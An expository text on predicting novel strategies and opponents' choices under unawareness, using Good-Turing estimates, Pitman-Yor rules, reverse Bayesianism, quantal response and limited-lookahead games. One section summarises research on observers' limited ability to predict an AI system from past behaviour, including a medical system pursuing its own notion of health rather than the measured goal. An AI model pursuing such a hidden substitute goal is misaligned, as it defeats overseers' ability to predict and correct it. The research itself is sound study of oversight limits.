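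In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1991) explains how to keep the symmetry without naming the strategies. A records which encounters involved the same strategy, rather than which strategy each party used. After three encounters the record might be {1, 3}, {2}, meaning that the first and third parties used the same strategy and the second used a different one. A can assign probabilities to such groupings before it has heard of any strategy. The natural symmetry is now that two groupings are equally probable if they have the same number of groups of each size, so {1, 3}, {2} is as likely as {1}, {2, 3}. Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for these beliefs. By this theorem, A reasons as if some strategies had fixed frequencies and any remaining probability belonged to strategies that turn up only once.

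Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate of the chance of seeing something new while they were working on German ciphers during the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Any one of A's 50 encounters would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 49 if A saw its strategy exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of such encounters. On average it exactly equals the chance that the fiftieth encounter brings a new strategy after 49, and the chance for the fifty-first is usually very close to that.

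A's record gives an estimate of 3/50, or 0.06. Sign is then worth 5.9 and Guard 4.9, so A signs. If the record had contained 26 cases of Fair, 18 of Tough and six different tricks, the estimate would have been 0.12. Sign would then be worth 4.3 and Guard 4.8, and A would pay for the safeguards.

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) points out that the estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A does not have to know whether there are ten possible tricks or ten thousand. The estimate does require the encounters to be independent draws from the same distribution, and 50 encounters is a small sample. If samples of this size contained four or five single-use tricks on average, records with three or six would both be common, and A's choice would depend on which it happened to get.

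Very small probabilities can also be hard to estimate accurately. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a result by Ohannessian and Dahleh that the error may stay large relative to the quantity being estimated, however much data is collected, unless the frequencies of rare kinds fall off in a regular way. In the present contract, an estimate of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.003 would not change A's choice. But if signing could cost 2,000, the break-even probability would be about 0.0013, and the same error would lead A to make the wrong choice.

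The count also depends on what A regards as the same strategy. If A distinguishes parties by the exact wording of their emails, all 50 are unique and the estimate is 1. If it distinguishes only "kept the deal" from "broke it", no new strategy is possible. A sensible rule is to count two plans as the same if A would do about equally well against either, both when it signs and when it guards. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* applies the estimate to "interesting" items alone, while still dividing by all the observations. So if only four of the six tricks would have hurt a party that signed, the estimated chance of a new and harmful one is 4/50, or 0.08, below the break-even point for a loss of 20.

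### Rules that keep a place for novelty

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new strategy is zero when every strategy in the record has occurred at least twice, but this does not mean that nothing new can happen. An alternative is to allow for new kinds in the prediction rule from the start. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan did this in 1838 by adding to Laplace's rule one extra category for sorts "not yet come out".

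Zabell describes the rule with an urn in which each colour is a known strategy and black means a new one. The urn at first holds a single black ball. Whenever A draws a coloured ball, it puts the ball back with another of the same colour. Whenever it draws the black ball, it puts that back with a ball of a new colour. If the black ball has weight *θ* and every other ball has weight 1, then after *n* draws the chance that the next one gives a new strategy is *θ*/(*θ* + *n*). Probability theorists call this the Chinese restaurant process.

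The rule looks arbitrary, and De Morgan did not justify it. Zabell's justification uses Kingman's work. It starts with a standard prior that treats a fixed number of categories alike, then lets the number of categories grow without limit while the prior's weight on each one shrinks in proportion. In the limit, the probability of any particular category falls to zero, but the agent still has definite beliefs about how common the most common category is, how common the second most common is, and so on. These beliefs lead to De Morgan's rule, with *θ* in place of his 1.

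Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how to infer an agent's *θ* from its bets. After one encounter, the agent's probability that the second party does something different is *θ*/(1 + *θ*). If the agent cares only about expected money and would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if this happens, its *θ* is 1. If it would pay up to 86 cents, its *θ* is about 6. After 50 encounters, the agent with the lower *θ* assigns the catch-all a probability of 0.02 and signs, while the agent with the higher *θ* assigns it 0.11 and guards.

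In the Chinese restaurant rule the chance of novelty depends only on the number of encounters. An agent that met 20 strategies in 50 encounters and an agent that met two would give the same probability to a new one, if they started with the same *θ*. This contradicts the inductive argument above, which treats past surprises as evidence of further ones. A more general rule, which Pitman (1995), in *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*, helped to develop and which statisticians often name after Pitman and Yor, corrects this with a second parameter, *α*, between 0 and 1. If *k* is the number of different strategies seen so far, then:

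- the chance of a new strategy is (*αk* + *θ*)/(*n* + *θ*);
- the chance of a known strategy seen *m* times is (*m* − *α*)/(*n* + *θ*).

In the urn, every discovery now also adds a little black weight. Schipper proves that an agent must use this rule if its beliefs about groupings are symmetric, it rules out no grouping, its probability for a known kind depends only on *n* and how often that kind has occurred, and its probability for a new kind depends only on *n* and *k*. The table applies the rules to both versions of A's record.

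| Rule | Three tricks (*k* = 5) | Six tricks (*k* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Chinese restaurant, *θ* = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pitman-Yor, *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Kuipers, *δ* = 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The Pitman-Yor and Good-Turing figures are similar because *αk* is close to the number of kinds seen only once in a long record that follows the Pitman-Yor rule. In such a record, the share of kinds seen only once approaches *α*. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) examines the relationship between the two approaches in detail.

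The last row is a rule the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973, which sets the chance of something new at (*k* + *δ*/2)/(*n* + *δ*). It treats "new or old" roughly like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, so the chance of novelty need not fall towards zero as it does under the Chinese restaurant and Pitman-Yor rules. The rule violates the symmetry between groupings. That is a defect for species in a forest, because the early discoveries are bound to be the common species and the later ones harder to find, but the rule may be closer to the truth for people who invent new tricks.

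### After a discovery

Suppose A had set aside 0.06 for the catch-all, leaving 0.564 for Fair and 0.376 for Tough. It then rereads clause 14 and thinks of Loophole. The best-known rule for this situation is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility and learns nothing else, the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses should stay the same. A might now give Loophole 0.20 and keep 0.05 for whatever else it may have missed. A must then split the remaining 0.75 between Fair and Tough in the same 3 to 2 ratio as before, giving them 0.45 and 0.30.

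The rule does not determine how much probability Loophole should get. The Pitman-Yor rule does, and Schipper shows that it also preserves the old ratios, but it assumes that A discovers a strategy by seeing somebody use it. Here A has only read a clause, so A has to base Loophole's probability on something else, such as whether B would profit from it.

*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) retells Anna Mahtani's counterexample to a simple version of reverse Bayesianism. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability ½ to the singer being the landlord and ½ to it being Bob, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also ½. Then you realise there may be a second tenant. If all the old ratios must stay the same, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must remain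 equally probable, so you cannot give any probability to the singer being the second tenant.

Applying the rule only to the most specific hypotheses on the old list, here "the landlord" and "Bob", avoids this problem. Pettigrew has an example against this version too. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give probability ⅓ each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably decide that you should have started with four positions at ¼ each. "Liberal" would then rise to ½, making it twice as probable as "conservative", when before they were equally probable.

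Pettigrew then asks whether any rule could be as firm for awareness growth as Bayes' rule is for evidence. He takes six arguments for updating by Bayes' rule and adapts each to awareness growth. Some concern plans that an agent makes before the evidence arrives. The agent can list what it might learn, decide how it would respond to each item, and calculate which plan has the highest expected value. It cannot do this for possibilities it has not conceived, because listing them would require conceiving of them, so these arguments impose no constraint on how it responds to awareness growth. Other arguments require only that the agent's present probabilities be an average of those it might come to adopt. Almost any response meets this requirement, because one can always imagine some other discovery that would prompt an opposite, balancing response.

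In the remaining arguments, the agent's new probabilities are judged by its old ones. If the discovery only divides an old hypothesis into finer ones, the old hypotheses must keep exactly their old probabilities, which is too strict for the case of Jan. If it adds a hypothesis outside the old list, as Loophole does, the old probabilities do not cover all the cases, so the calculation cannot be done. Pettigrew concludes that the old probabilities bind an agent only as long as it still accepts them, and that awareness growth undermines this acceptance more often than evidence does. Usually this affects only related probabilities, so a new thought about Jan's politics gives you no reason to revise your estimate of the number of white rhinos.

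He says that people tend to abandon their old probabilities when they realise that they would have started with different ones had they known of the new possibility. This suggests that A can rely on reverse Bayesianism for its ratio of Fair to Tough, which comes from counting 28 cases of one and 19 of the other. Knowing about Loophole earlier would not have changed the count, so the ratio should stay the same. If A had instead split its probability evenly over the strategies on its list, a longer list would be a good reason to start again.

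How A learns of Loophole can also matter. If B points out clause 14, A learns something about B, because a party that meant to exploit the clause would have kept quiet. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) handles this by applying reverse Bayesianism only to the opponent types that the newly aware player cannot rule out. A would likewise discard any hypothesis that B's remark contradicts, then preserve the probability ratios among the rest.

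### Discoveries that need only more thought

A already had the text of clause 14 when it failed to think of Loophole. One proposal is to treat this kind of unawareness as unfinished computation, because the agent has the relevant facts but has not yet combined them. The agent can then estimate how much its answer would change with further thought, even though it cannot say what it would think of.

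Let *v* = 2.6 be Sign's current advantage over Guard, and let *R* be the expected square of the total change that further thought would make to it. Assume that A cannot predict the direction of the change. Cantelli's inequality then implies that the probability of unlimited thought reversing the ranking is at most *R*/(*R* + *v*²). If A expects a typical change of 1, the bound is 1/7.76, or about 0.13. If it expects a change of 3, the bound is 0.57 and A should keep reading. A can estimate *R* from how much its answer has moved so far and whether the movements are getting smaller. Chess programs similarly search for longer when their preferred move keeps changing, and stop once it has settled.

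The method works best if the agent tends to think of the most important considerations first. This is doubtful for a contract, because B's lawyers may have put the loophole where a tired reader would stop. The assumption about direction is also doubtful, because most surprises in a draft written by the other side are bad. An agent that knows this should lower *v* before reading further. No amount of thought can reveal a strategy that depends on facts A does not have. A can use the calculation to decide when to stop reading, but the calculation still needs a catch-all for what reading would not uncover.

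### Opponents who adapt

All the estimates from A's record assume that the next party resembles the previous ones. As Schipper states, the sampling procedure must not change from one draw to the next. Butterfly collecting meets this condition fairly well, since a species' rarity doesn't depend on what the collector expects. B, however, may choose Loophole precisely because nobody has used it before. Parties also learn from each other, hire new lawyers, or hand their negotiations to software that is replaced by a newer version a few months later. In each case the order of the record carries information, so exchangeability fails.

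A's own defences can make new tricks more likely. Under the Chinese restaurant rule with *θ* = 1, the three old tricks together have a probability of 3/51 and a new one has 1/51. But the new draft blocks the old tricks, and if the parties that would have used them now look for something else, their probability moves to the catch-all, which rises from 0.02 to 0.08. A's record may also omit some past tricks, because it contains only those that A noticed.

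A can respond by using only encounters with parties that resemble the present one, but this leaves a smaller sample. With ten recent encounters, one trick seen only once gives an estimate of 0.10, which equals the break-even point, so one more or one fewer such trick would determine A's choice.

A can also apply the symmetry assumption to generations of opponents, which might be exchangeable even if individual encounters from different generations are not. Suppose A has met eight generations of negotiating software, and three of them did something new and harmful in their first dealings with it. Laplace's rule with two categories then gives (3 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.4, for the first dealings with a ninth. This is a crude figure from very little data, but it is more relevant to a new generation than the 0.06 from the pooled record. It also fails if the generations differ in kind, for example because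 the newest is much more capable than the others.

If neither remedy is available, A can treat the estimate from its record as a minimum. This is reasonable if opponents gain by surprising A, but not if they mostly copy each other's successful tricks, since new ones are then rarer. A minimum above the break-even probability justifies Guard, but one below it doesn't justify Sign, because the true probability may be higher. A patient opponent could exploit an agent that signed whenever the estimate was below break-even, by behaving well until the estimate had fallen and a large contract came up. To judge that risk, A has to consider what B stands to gain.

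## Predicting from an opponent's goals when its moves are unknown

An agent can sometimes predict the outcome a capable opponent will reach without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, illustrates this with chess. Suppose a weak player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The onlooker can only guess the move that looks best to a weak player, and would guess the same move for either man in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore doesn't change the onlooker's predictions of single moves, but it does change the predicted result. The onlooker gives a high probability to the enormous class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against the belief that he is stronger.

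Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn but can be confident of arriving. To predict this, the passenger must know the driver's goal and how competent the driver is, including how well the driver knows the city. Being able to predict the outcome but almost none of the moves may be enough for A, whose payoffs depend on how the deal ends and not on which clause B invokes.

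Chess is an easy case because the game can end in only three ways and one player's win is the other's loss. If A knows that B wants money and is good at getting it, A can predict that B will do well out of a contract between them. Whether A will also do well depends on how their payoffs are connected.

### From payoffs to probabilities

Once A has read clause 14 and thought of Loophole, it can estimate what each of the three strategies is worth to B. It could then assume that B will choose the most profitable one, but A's estimates are rough and B may make mistakes. Quantal response is a model in which better strategies are more likely but not certain:

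P(*s*) = exp(*β* × *u*(*s*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *u*(*t*))

Here *u*(*s*) is B's expected payoff from strategy *s*, and the sum runs over all the strategies *t* on the list. The parameter *β* sets how strongly B's choice depends on payoff. At *β* = 0 every strategy is equally likely, and as *β* grows the probability concentrates on the best one. A strategy worth *d* more than another is exp(*βd*) times as likely, so only differences in payoff affect the probabilities.

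Suppose A would pay 20 on signing, and B expects A to sign. Playing Fair costs B 14 in work, which leaves 6. Tough takes less work but uses up time and goodwill, which leaves 5. With Loophole, B keeps the 20 and does almost nothing, but loses later business when others hear about it. Loophole is worth 4 to B if that business is worth 16, and 7 if it is worth 13.

| | Fair | Tough | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
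| **Payoff to B if it would lose 16 of later business** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability at *β* = 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| Probability at *β* = 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| **Payoff to B if it would lose 13 of later business** | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Probability at *β* = 0.2 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.402 |
| Probability at *β* = 2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |

A should sign in only one of the four cases, when Loophole is worth 4 to B and *β* is 2. Signing is safer with a high *β* if B gains most from honesty, but riskier if B gains most from cheating.

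A could estimate *β* from its record of 28 parties that played Fair and 19 that played Tough. If they all faced the payoffs above, *β* is ln(28/19), or about 0.39, and Loophole has a probability of 0.22 if it is worth 4. But only three of the 50 parties used any trick at all. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the formula assumes B has noticed every strategy on the list, and many of those parties may never have thought of a trick. (How to draw up the list is a later subject.)

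A's and B's payoffs depend on each other's moves. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows the formula, with payoffs calculated from the other players' probabilities. Wolpert's *Statistical prediction of the outcome of a game* credits the idea to McKelvey and Palfrey, who published it in 1995. At least one such equilibrium exists for any values of *β*, and there may be several.

### Error or hidden differences

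On one reading, *β* describes B's mistakes. B miscalculates or has not yet learned what works, and the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often B makes it. On the other reading, *β* describes A's ignorance of B. B makes no mistakes, but its payoffs include a private component that A cannot see, such as a cash shortage or pride in its work. The formula holds exactly if these components are independent across strategies and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/*β*. That is 0.64 at *β* = 2, but at *β* = 0.2 it is 6.4, which is more than the gap between any two strategies in the table.

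Both readings give the same probabilities for a single choice but different predictions for the next one. If B used Loophole by mistake, it is no more likely than before to use it again, but if it did so because of a cash shortage, it will probably use it again while the shortage lasts. On the first reading, better advisers for B would raise *β*, while on the second, A could raise it by learning more about B.

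The formula can also be justified without either story. The entropy of a probability distribution, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The quantal response has the highest entropy of all the mixed strategies that earn B a given average payoff. So if A knows B's average payoff but nothing else about how B chooses, the formula gives the prediction that assumes the least beyond what A knows.

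### A distribution over whole profiles

An equilibrium concept divides combinations of strategies into possible and impossible ones, without giving the probability of each possible one. In *A Predictive Theory of Games*, Wolpert (2005) argues that an outside observer should treat a game like any other physical system and assign probabilities to all its possible states. A state here is a profile of mixed strategies, one for each player. Wolpert calls this approach predictive game theory.

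The observer starts with the payoffs, a value of *β* for each player, and a prior proportional to exp(*α* × entropy) over strategy profiles. A larger *α* favours more spread-out strategies. The observer then keeps only the profiles in which each player earns, on average, what a quantal response with that player's *β* would earn against the others. It rescales the prior over these profiles to get the final distribution. *A Predictive Theory of Games* describes this as fixing "how smart" each player is while leaving open how it reasons.

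This is a weaker assumption than quantal response. Suppose Loophole is worth 4 to B and *β* is 2. The quantal response gives Loophole a probability of 0.016 and earns B an average of 5.85. But B would also earn about 5.85 by playing Fair with probability 0.925 and Loophole with 0.075. Wolpert's method keeps both strategies, while the formula alone allows only the first.

One of Wolpert's examples has two fully rational players who each choose *a* or *b*. Both get 2 if they choose *a*, both get 1 if they choose *b*, and they get nothing if they differ. Only the three Nash equilibria survive: both choose *a*, both choose *b*, or each chooses *a* with probability one third. The pure equilibria have zero entropy, and the mixed one has an entropy of 0.64 per player, or 1.27 in total. With *α* = 1, the mixed equilibrium therefore gets exp(1.27), or about 3.57, times the weight of each pure one.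 (Wolpert's printed formula counts only one player's entropy, which gives it less.) The probabilities are then 0.18 for each pure equilibrium and 0.64 for the mixed one. Averaging over the three gives a prediction for the moves:

| | Other chooses *a* | Other chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **One chooses *a*** | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| **One chooses *b*** | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The observer is certain that both players are rational, yet in this table neither plays a best response to the other. Each chooses *a* with probability 0.39, and *a* is the better choice against such an opponent. The moves are also correlated, although the players choose independently. Seeing one player choose *a* raises the probability that the other did so from 0.39 to 0.64, because it is evidence about which equilibrium they are in. Both effects arise only because the observer doesn't know the equilibrium.

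The example also shows a weakness of the entropy prior, because the worse outcome, 1 each, comes out nearly twice as likely as the better one. Few people would expect that of two rational players. Wolpert claims only that the prior is a reasonable place to start, not that it is the best choice.

To turn the distribution into a single prediction, the observer needs a loss function, which measures how bad each kind of mistake is. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss, so two observers with the same information can rightly make different predictions. For example, A loses far more by wrongly ruling out Loophole than by wrongly expecting it. Its best single guess is therefore Loophole once the probability passes the break-even point of about 0.10, even though B will probably do something else. Wolpert and Bono (2014), in *Distribution-valued Solution Concepts*, note that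 this procedure always selects one profile, whereas equilibrium concepts often leave several. They apply it to two firms that each decide how much to produce.

An observer could also pick the most probable profile. For one player in a fixed environment, that profile is the quantal response. With several players, it usually differs from the quantal response equilibrium, because a change in one player's strategy changes what the others can earn. The difference should shrink in very large games where no player has much effect on another, provided the players are close to fully rational.

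A distribution also suits situations without fixed rules. In *Predicting Behavior in Unstructured Bargaining with a Probability Distribution*, Wolpert and Bono note that experiments on free-form bargaining typically produce many different outcomes, while Nash's classic theory of bargaining predicts only one. They adapt Nash's axioms to yield a distribution over outcomes, and prove that some of the axioms imply that the distribution follows a power law.

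However, predictive game theory is less helpful than it seems for an agent worried that its list of possible moves is incomplete. The theory covers every way of mixing the listed moves, which corrects the narrowness of equilibrium predictions, but none of its profiles include an unlisted move.

### How much an unforeseen strategy can cost

A can use B's goals to draw conclusions even about strategies that A has not thought of. If A signs, B can always play Fair and get 6, so a capable B will use a strategy missing from A's list only if it expects to get at least 6 from it. A can therefore rule out every outcome that gives B less than 6, and A will get at least its lowest payoff among the remaining outcomes.

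If A and B share the same interests, for instance as equal partners in a venture, any outcome that B prefers to Fair is also better for A. An unforeseen strategy can then hurt A only if B misjudges it. If their interests are opposed, any strategy that B prefers to all those on A's list is worse for A than all of them. A's worst possible outcome is B's best, and a capable B will come close to achieving it.

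The contract falls between these extremes. If A pays the full 20 on signing, it can lose 20, and knowing B's goal does not reduce this worst-case loss, because B might gain by keeping the money and delivering nothing. Suppose instead that A pays 5 on signing and 15 on delivery. Without the second payment, B gets at most 5, which is less than the 6 it would get from Fair. So a capable B that cares only about money will avoid every strategy, known or unknown, that leaves the 15 unpaid. B could still trigger the second payment without really delivering, so A should concentrate on the clause that defines delivery when reading the contract.

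The margin in this argument is only 1, so if B slightly misjudges its own payoffs, it might still take the first payment and leave. Paying 2 on signing and 18 on delivery would widen the margin to 4. The argument also requires A to know the range of possible outcomes. If B could sell A's designs to a competitor, both B's gain and A's loss might fall outside that range. Still, it is usually easier to list possible losses than the ways they could happen.

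### When the environment changes

Kasparov's record is good evidence about his next game because the rules of chess stay the same. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an AI system whose environment changes. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer knows the utility and sees the system's actions and their results. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment.

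In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, P and Q. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart, and blood pressure has two levels.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with P | Recovers with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
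| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts every patient at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen the other three types at level 1. Under one causal model that fits all the data, Q would cure 80% of patients and P 20%, while under another that fits equally well, Q would cure 40% and P 80%. The observer does not know which model the system has, so cannot predict which treatment the system will choose.

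The observer can still put limits on the system's preference. Among the 40% of patients already at level 1, the known advantage of Q is 0.2 of the whole population, since type 1 recovers only with Q. Among the other 60%, Q could be better or worse by as much as 0.6. In the system's model, the overall advantage of Q therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer could rule out P only if the whole range were above zero. For example, if 90% of patients had been at level 1 and Q's known advantage among them were 0.45 of the population, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55 and the system would certainly choose Q. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that whenever it fails for an action, some model that fits the data makes that action the best.

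Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer and the system know only that some mechanism has changed, not how it changed, the observer cannot rule out any action, however much past behaviour it has seen. The range also widens if the observer does not assume that the system's model is exactly right. In the medical example, allowing a small error widens it to between −0.55 and 0.88.

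This is consistent with the chess example, which concerned outcomes. The best treatment cures 80% of patients in both models, so an observer who trusted the system to be competent in the new environment could predict an 80% recovery rate without knowing which treatment it would choose. But good results in the old environment do not show that the system will be competent in the new one. If the first model is true and the system uses the second, it will choose P and cure only 20% of patients.

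These results are worst-case because they cover every model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer with good reason to think some models more likely than others could predict more. But the difficulty also arises outside AI. If all of A's 50 earlier contracts were small, an observer may learn little from them about what the same parties would do with a large one.

### If A is wrong about the goal

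All these methods assume that the opponent's goal is known, or nearly so. Kadane and Larkey treated an opponent's goals as an empirical question, and A may get the answer wrong. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If that notion counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover by the official measure, the calculated range for the advantage of Q widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no known connection between the two goals, the range is −1 to 1, and the observer can infer nothing about the system's choice from its past behaviour.

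In the quantal response formula, a mistake about B's goals distorts the predicted odds more when *β* is higher. If A assumes Loophole is worth 4 to B when it is really worth 7, A understates the odds of B choosing Loophole over Fair by a factor of 1.8 at *β* = 0.2 and about 400 at *β* = 2. So the more competent A thinks B is, the more carefully A has to check what B wants. B may make this difficult, since a party that does not care about its reputation has good reason to act as if it did.

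A can assign probabilities to several possible goals for B. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.8 to Loophole being worth 4 to B, and 0.2 to it being worth 7. At *β* = 2, the probability that B chooses Loophole is then 0.8 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.867, or about 0.19, so A should pay for the safeguards even though B is probably trustworthy.

A list of goals can also be incomplete, although it is likely to be much shorter than a list of strategies. A might never have considered that B wants to drive it out of business. If that were B's goal, B would give up a profit of 6 to leave A without the work, so A could no longer argue that B will try to earn the second payment. The limit on the first payment still holds, because it depends only on how much A has handed over.

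## Opponents who look only a few steps ahead

An agent that knows its opponent's goals and available moves can still predict badly if it assumes that the opponent sees where those moves lead. Game theorists usually make this assumption. They solve a game by backward induction, which starts at the last decision, finds the best move there, assigns the resulting payoff to that position, and then does the same for the decision before it. Nobody can do this for all of chess, and many people fail to do it in much smaller games. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, ran experiments with a game small enough to solve by hand.

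### Nine items in a box

Two players take turns to remove one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. A player facing one item has therefore lost. A player facing two, three or four can leave one item and win. A player facing five has to leave two, three or four, and so loses against good play. A player facing six, seven or eight can leave five and win, so a player facing nine also loses against good play. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just removed.

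Now suppose a player considers only its own move and the opponent's reply, and treats any game still unfinished after that as an even chance. With four items or fewer it still plays perfectly, because it sees that leaving one item forces the opponent to take it. With six, seven or eight it cannot force a win within two moves, so every move looks equally good and it picks at random. A player who sees three moves ahead does a little better. With six items, it notices that leaving four or three would let the opponent leave it with one, so it correctly removes one, leaving five.

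| Items left | Winning move | Chance that a two-move player finds it | Chance that a three-move player finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Remove 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | Remove 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 6 | Remove 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4, 3 or 2 | Leave 1 | 1 | 1 |

An opponent who knows about the limit can exploit it. In Rampal's version, a win is worth 500 points to the first player but only 200 to the second, and a loss is worth 50. Before the game, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose choice counts. Against a perfect opponent, an expert should go second and win 200 points. But a two-move player who goes second finds the right reply only a third of the time, and otherwise the expert wins. Going first is then worth an average of ⅔ × 500 + ⅓ × 50 = 350 points, so the expert should go first, even though that position is lost by backward induction.

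The expert should also start by removing one item. All three opening moves are equally good against an opponent who looks two moves ahead. Against one who looks three moves ahead, removing one item and leaving eight is worth 350, compared with 275 for leaving seven and 50 for leaving six. The further the end of the game is beyond what the opponent can foresee, the more likely the opponent is to make a mistake.

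This plan is risky if the expert has misjudged the opponent, since going first against a perfect player earns 50 instead of 200. If the expert gives probability *q* to a two-move opponent and the rest to a perfect one, going first is better when *q* is above one half.

In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) study the same problem in games with hidden information, such as poker. Their short-sighted player looks a fixed number of moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the position with the highest estimated value. The other player, who can look ahead to the end of the game, commits to the strategy that best exploits this. It can compute that strategy quickly if the short-sighted player always knows its exact position, looks only one move ahead, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or to the other player's disadvantage. If any of these conditions fails,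 the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

The exploiter also has to know how its opponent estimates the value of a position, and if it is wrong, the opponent may exploit it instead. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) calls exact knowledge of these estimates "quite unrealistic" and extends an earlier version of the model to an exploiter who is unsure of them.

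### Players who have learned their own limits

A short-sighted player who has played a game many times will have learned something about how it tends to go. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, reviews two equilibrium concepts that build on this idea. In a limited-foresight equilibrium, each player forecasts only the next few periods, including its own moves, but does so correctly, and chooses what looks best on that forecast.

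In one example, a single agent chooses Up or Down at most three times and receives a payoff after each choice.

| Choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 1 |
| Up, Up, Up | 0, 2, −½ | 1½ |
| Up, Up, Down | 0, 2, −1 | 1 |
| Up, Down, Up | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Up, Down, Down | 0, 0, −1 | −1 |

With full foresight, the agent goes Up, Down, Up and gets 2. Suppose it sees only one period ahead and treats later choices as coin tosses. It knows from experience that after going Up it always goes Down next, although at the start it cannot see why. It therefore values Up at 0 + 0 + ½(2 − 1) = ½, and goes Down instead, which gives it 1.

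An agent without this self-knowledge would plan to go Up twice, value the plan at 1¼, and go Up. At the second choice it would see the final 2 on the other branch, change its mind and finish with 2, so in this example the agent does better without self-knowledge. Jehiel still finds the self-aware agent more plausible in the long run, because an agent without self-knowledge would notice, if it kept playing, that it never carried out its plan.

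With two players, longer foresight can be a disadvantage. In another of Jehiel's examples, player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column. They take turns moving forever, and the payoffs in each period depend on both players' latest choices.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2 sees one period ahead. If player 1 looks only at the current payoff, it answers R with U, which gives it 2 instead of 1. Choosing R would then give player 2 a payoff of 6 followed by 2, while L gives 5 followed by 5. Player 2 therefore stays with L, and player 1 gets 3 in every period. A far-sighted player 1 would keep playing D after R, because it expects player 2 to return to L either way, so D gives it 1 + 3 and U gives it 2 + 1. Looking further ahead can therefore lower player 1's average payoff from 3 to 2, because player 1 no longer punishes R with U and player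 2 can alternate between L and R.

Chess programs traditionally ignore such effects. They search to a fixed depth and assume that the opponent searches equally deep and values positions in exactly the opposite way. This assumption is cautious when one side's gain is the other's loss, but programs that make it miss chances to exploit a weaker opponent. It also makes little sense in a negotiation where both sides can gain.

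Jehiel's other concept, the analogy-based expectation equilibrium, concerns players who remember only averages. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue.

| Who stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, at the first move | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2, at the second move | 8/3 | 2 |
| Player 1, at the third move | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 4 |

Player 1 would stop at the third move, so player 2 should stop at the second and get 2. But suppose player 2 lumps player 1's two decisions together and has learned only how often player 1 continues overall. In equilibrium player 1 continues at the first move and stops at the third, so the overall rate is one half. Player 2 therefore expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2½ from continuing, so it continues and gets 1. The rate it learned is correct on average but wrong for the third move, the only one that matters to its choice. A would make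 the same mistake if parties like B tended to behave well early in a contract and cheat on the last instalment, and A had recorded only how often they behaved well.

### Judging how far an opponent sees

In both of Jehiel's concepts, the limits are fixed and nobody tries to work out another player's limit. In Rampal's Limited Foresight Equilibrium, players differ in how far they see, are unsure how far their opponent sees, and can learn about it from the opponent's moves. Rampal applied the model to the box game with three types of player:

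- A short-sighted player plays like the two-move player above.
- A middling player plays perfectly once the game starts, but does not realise in advance that going second is better.
- A far-sighted player sees everything and assigns a probability to each type of opponent.

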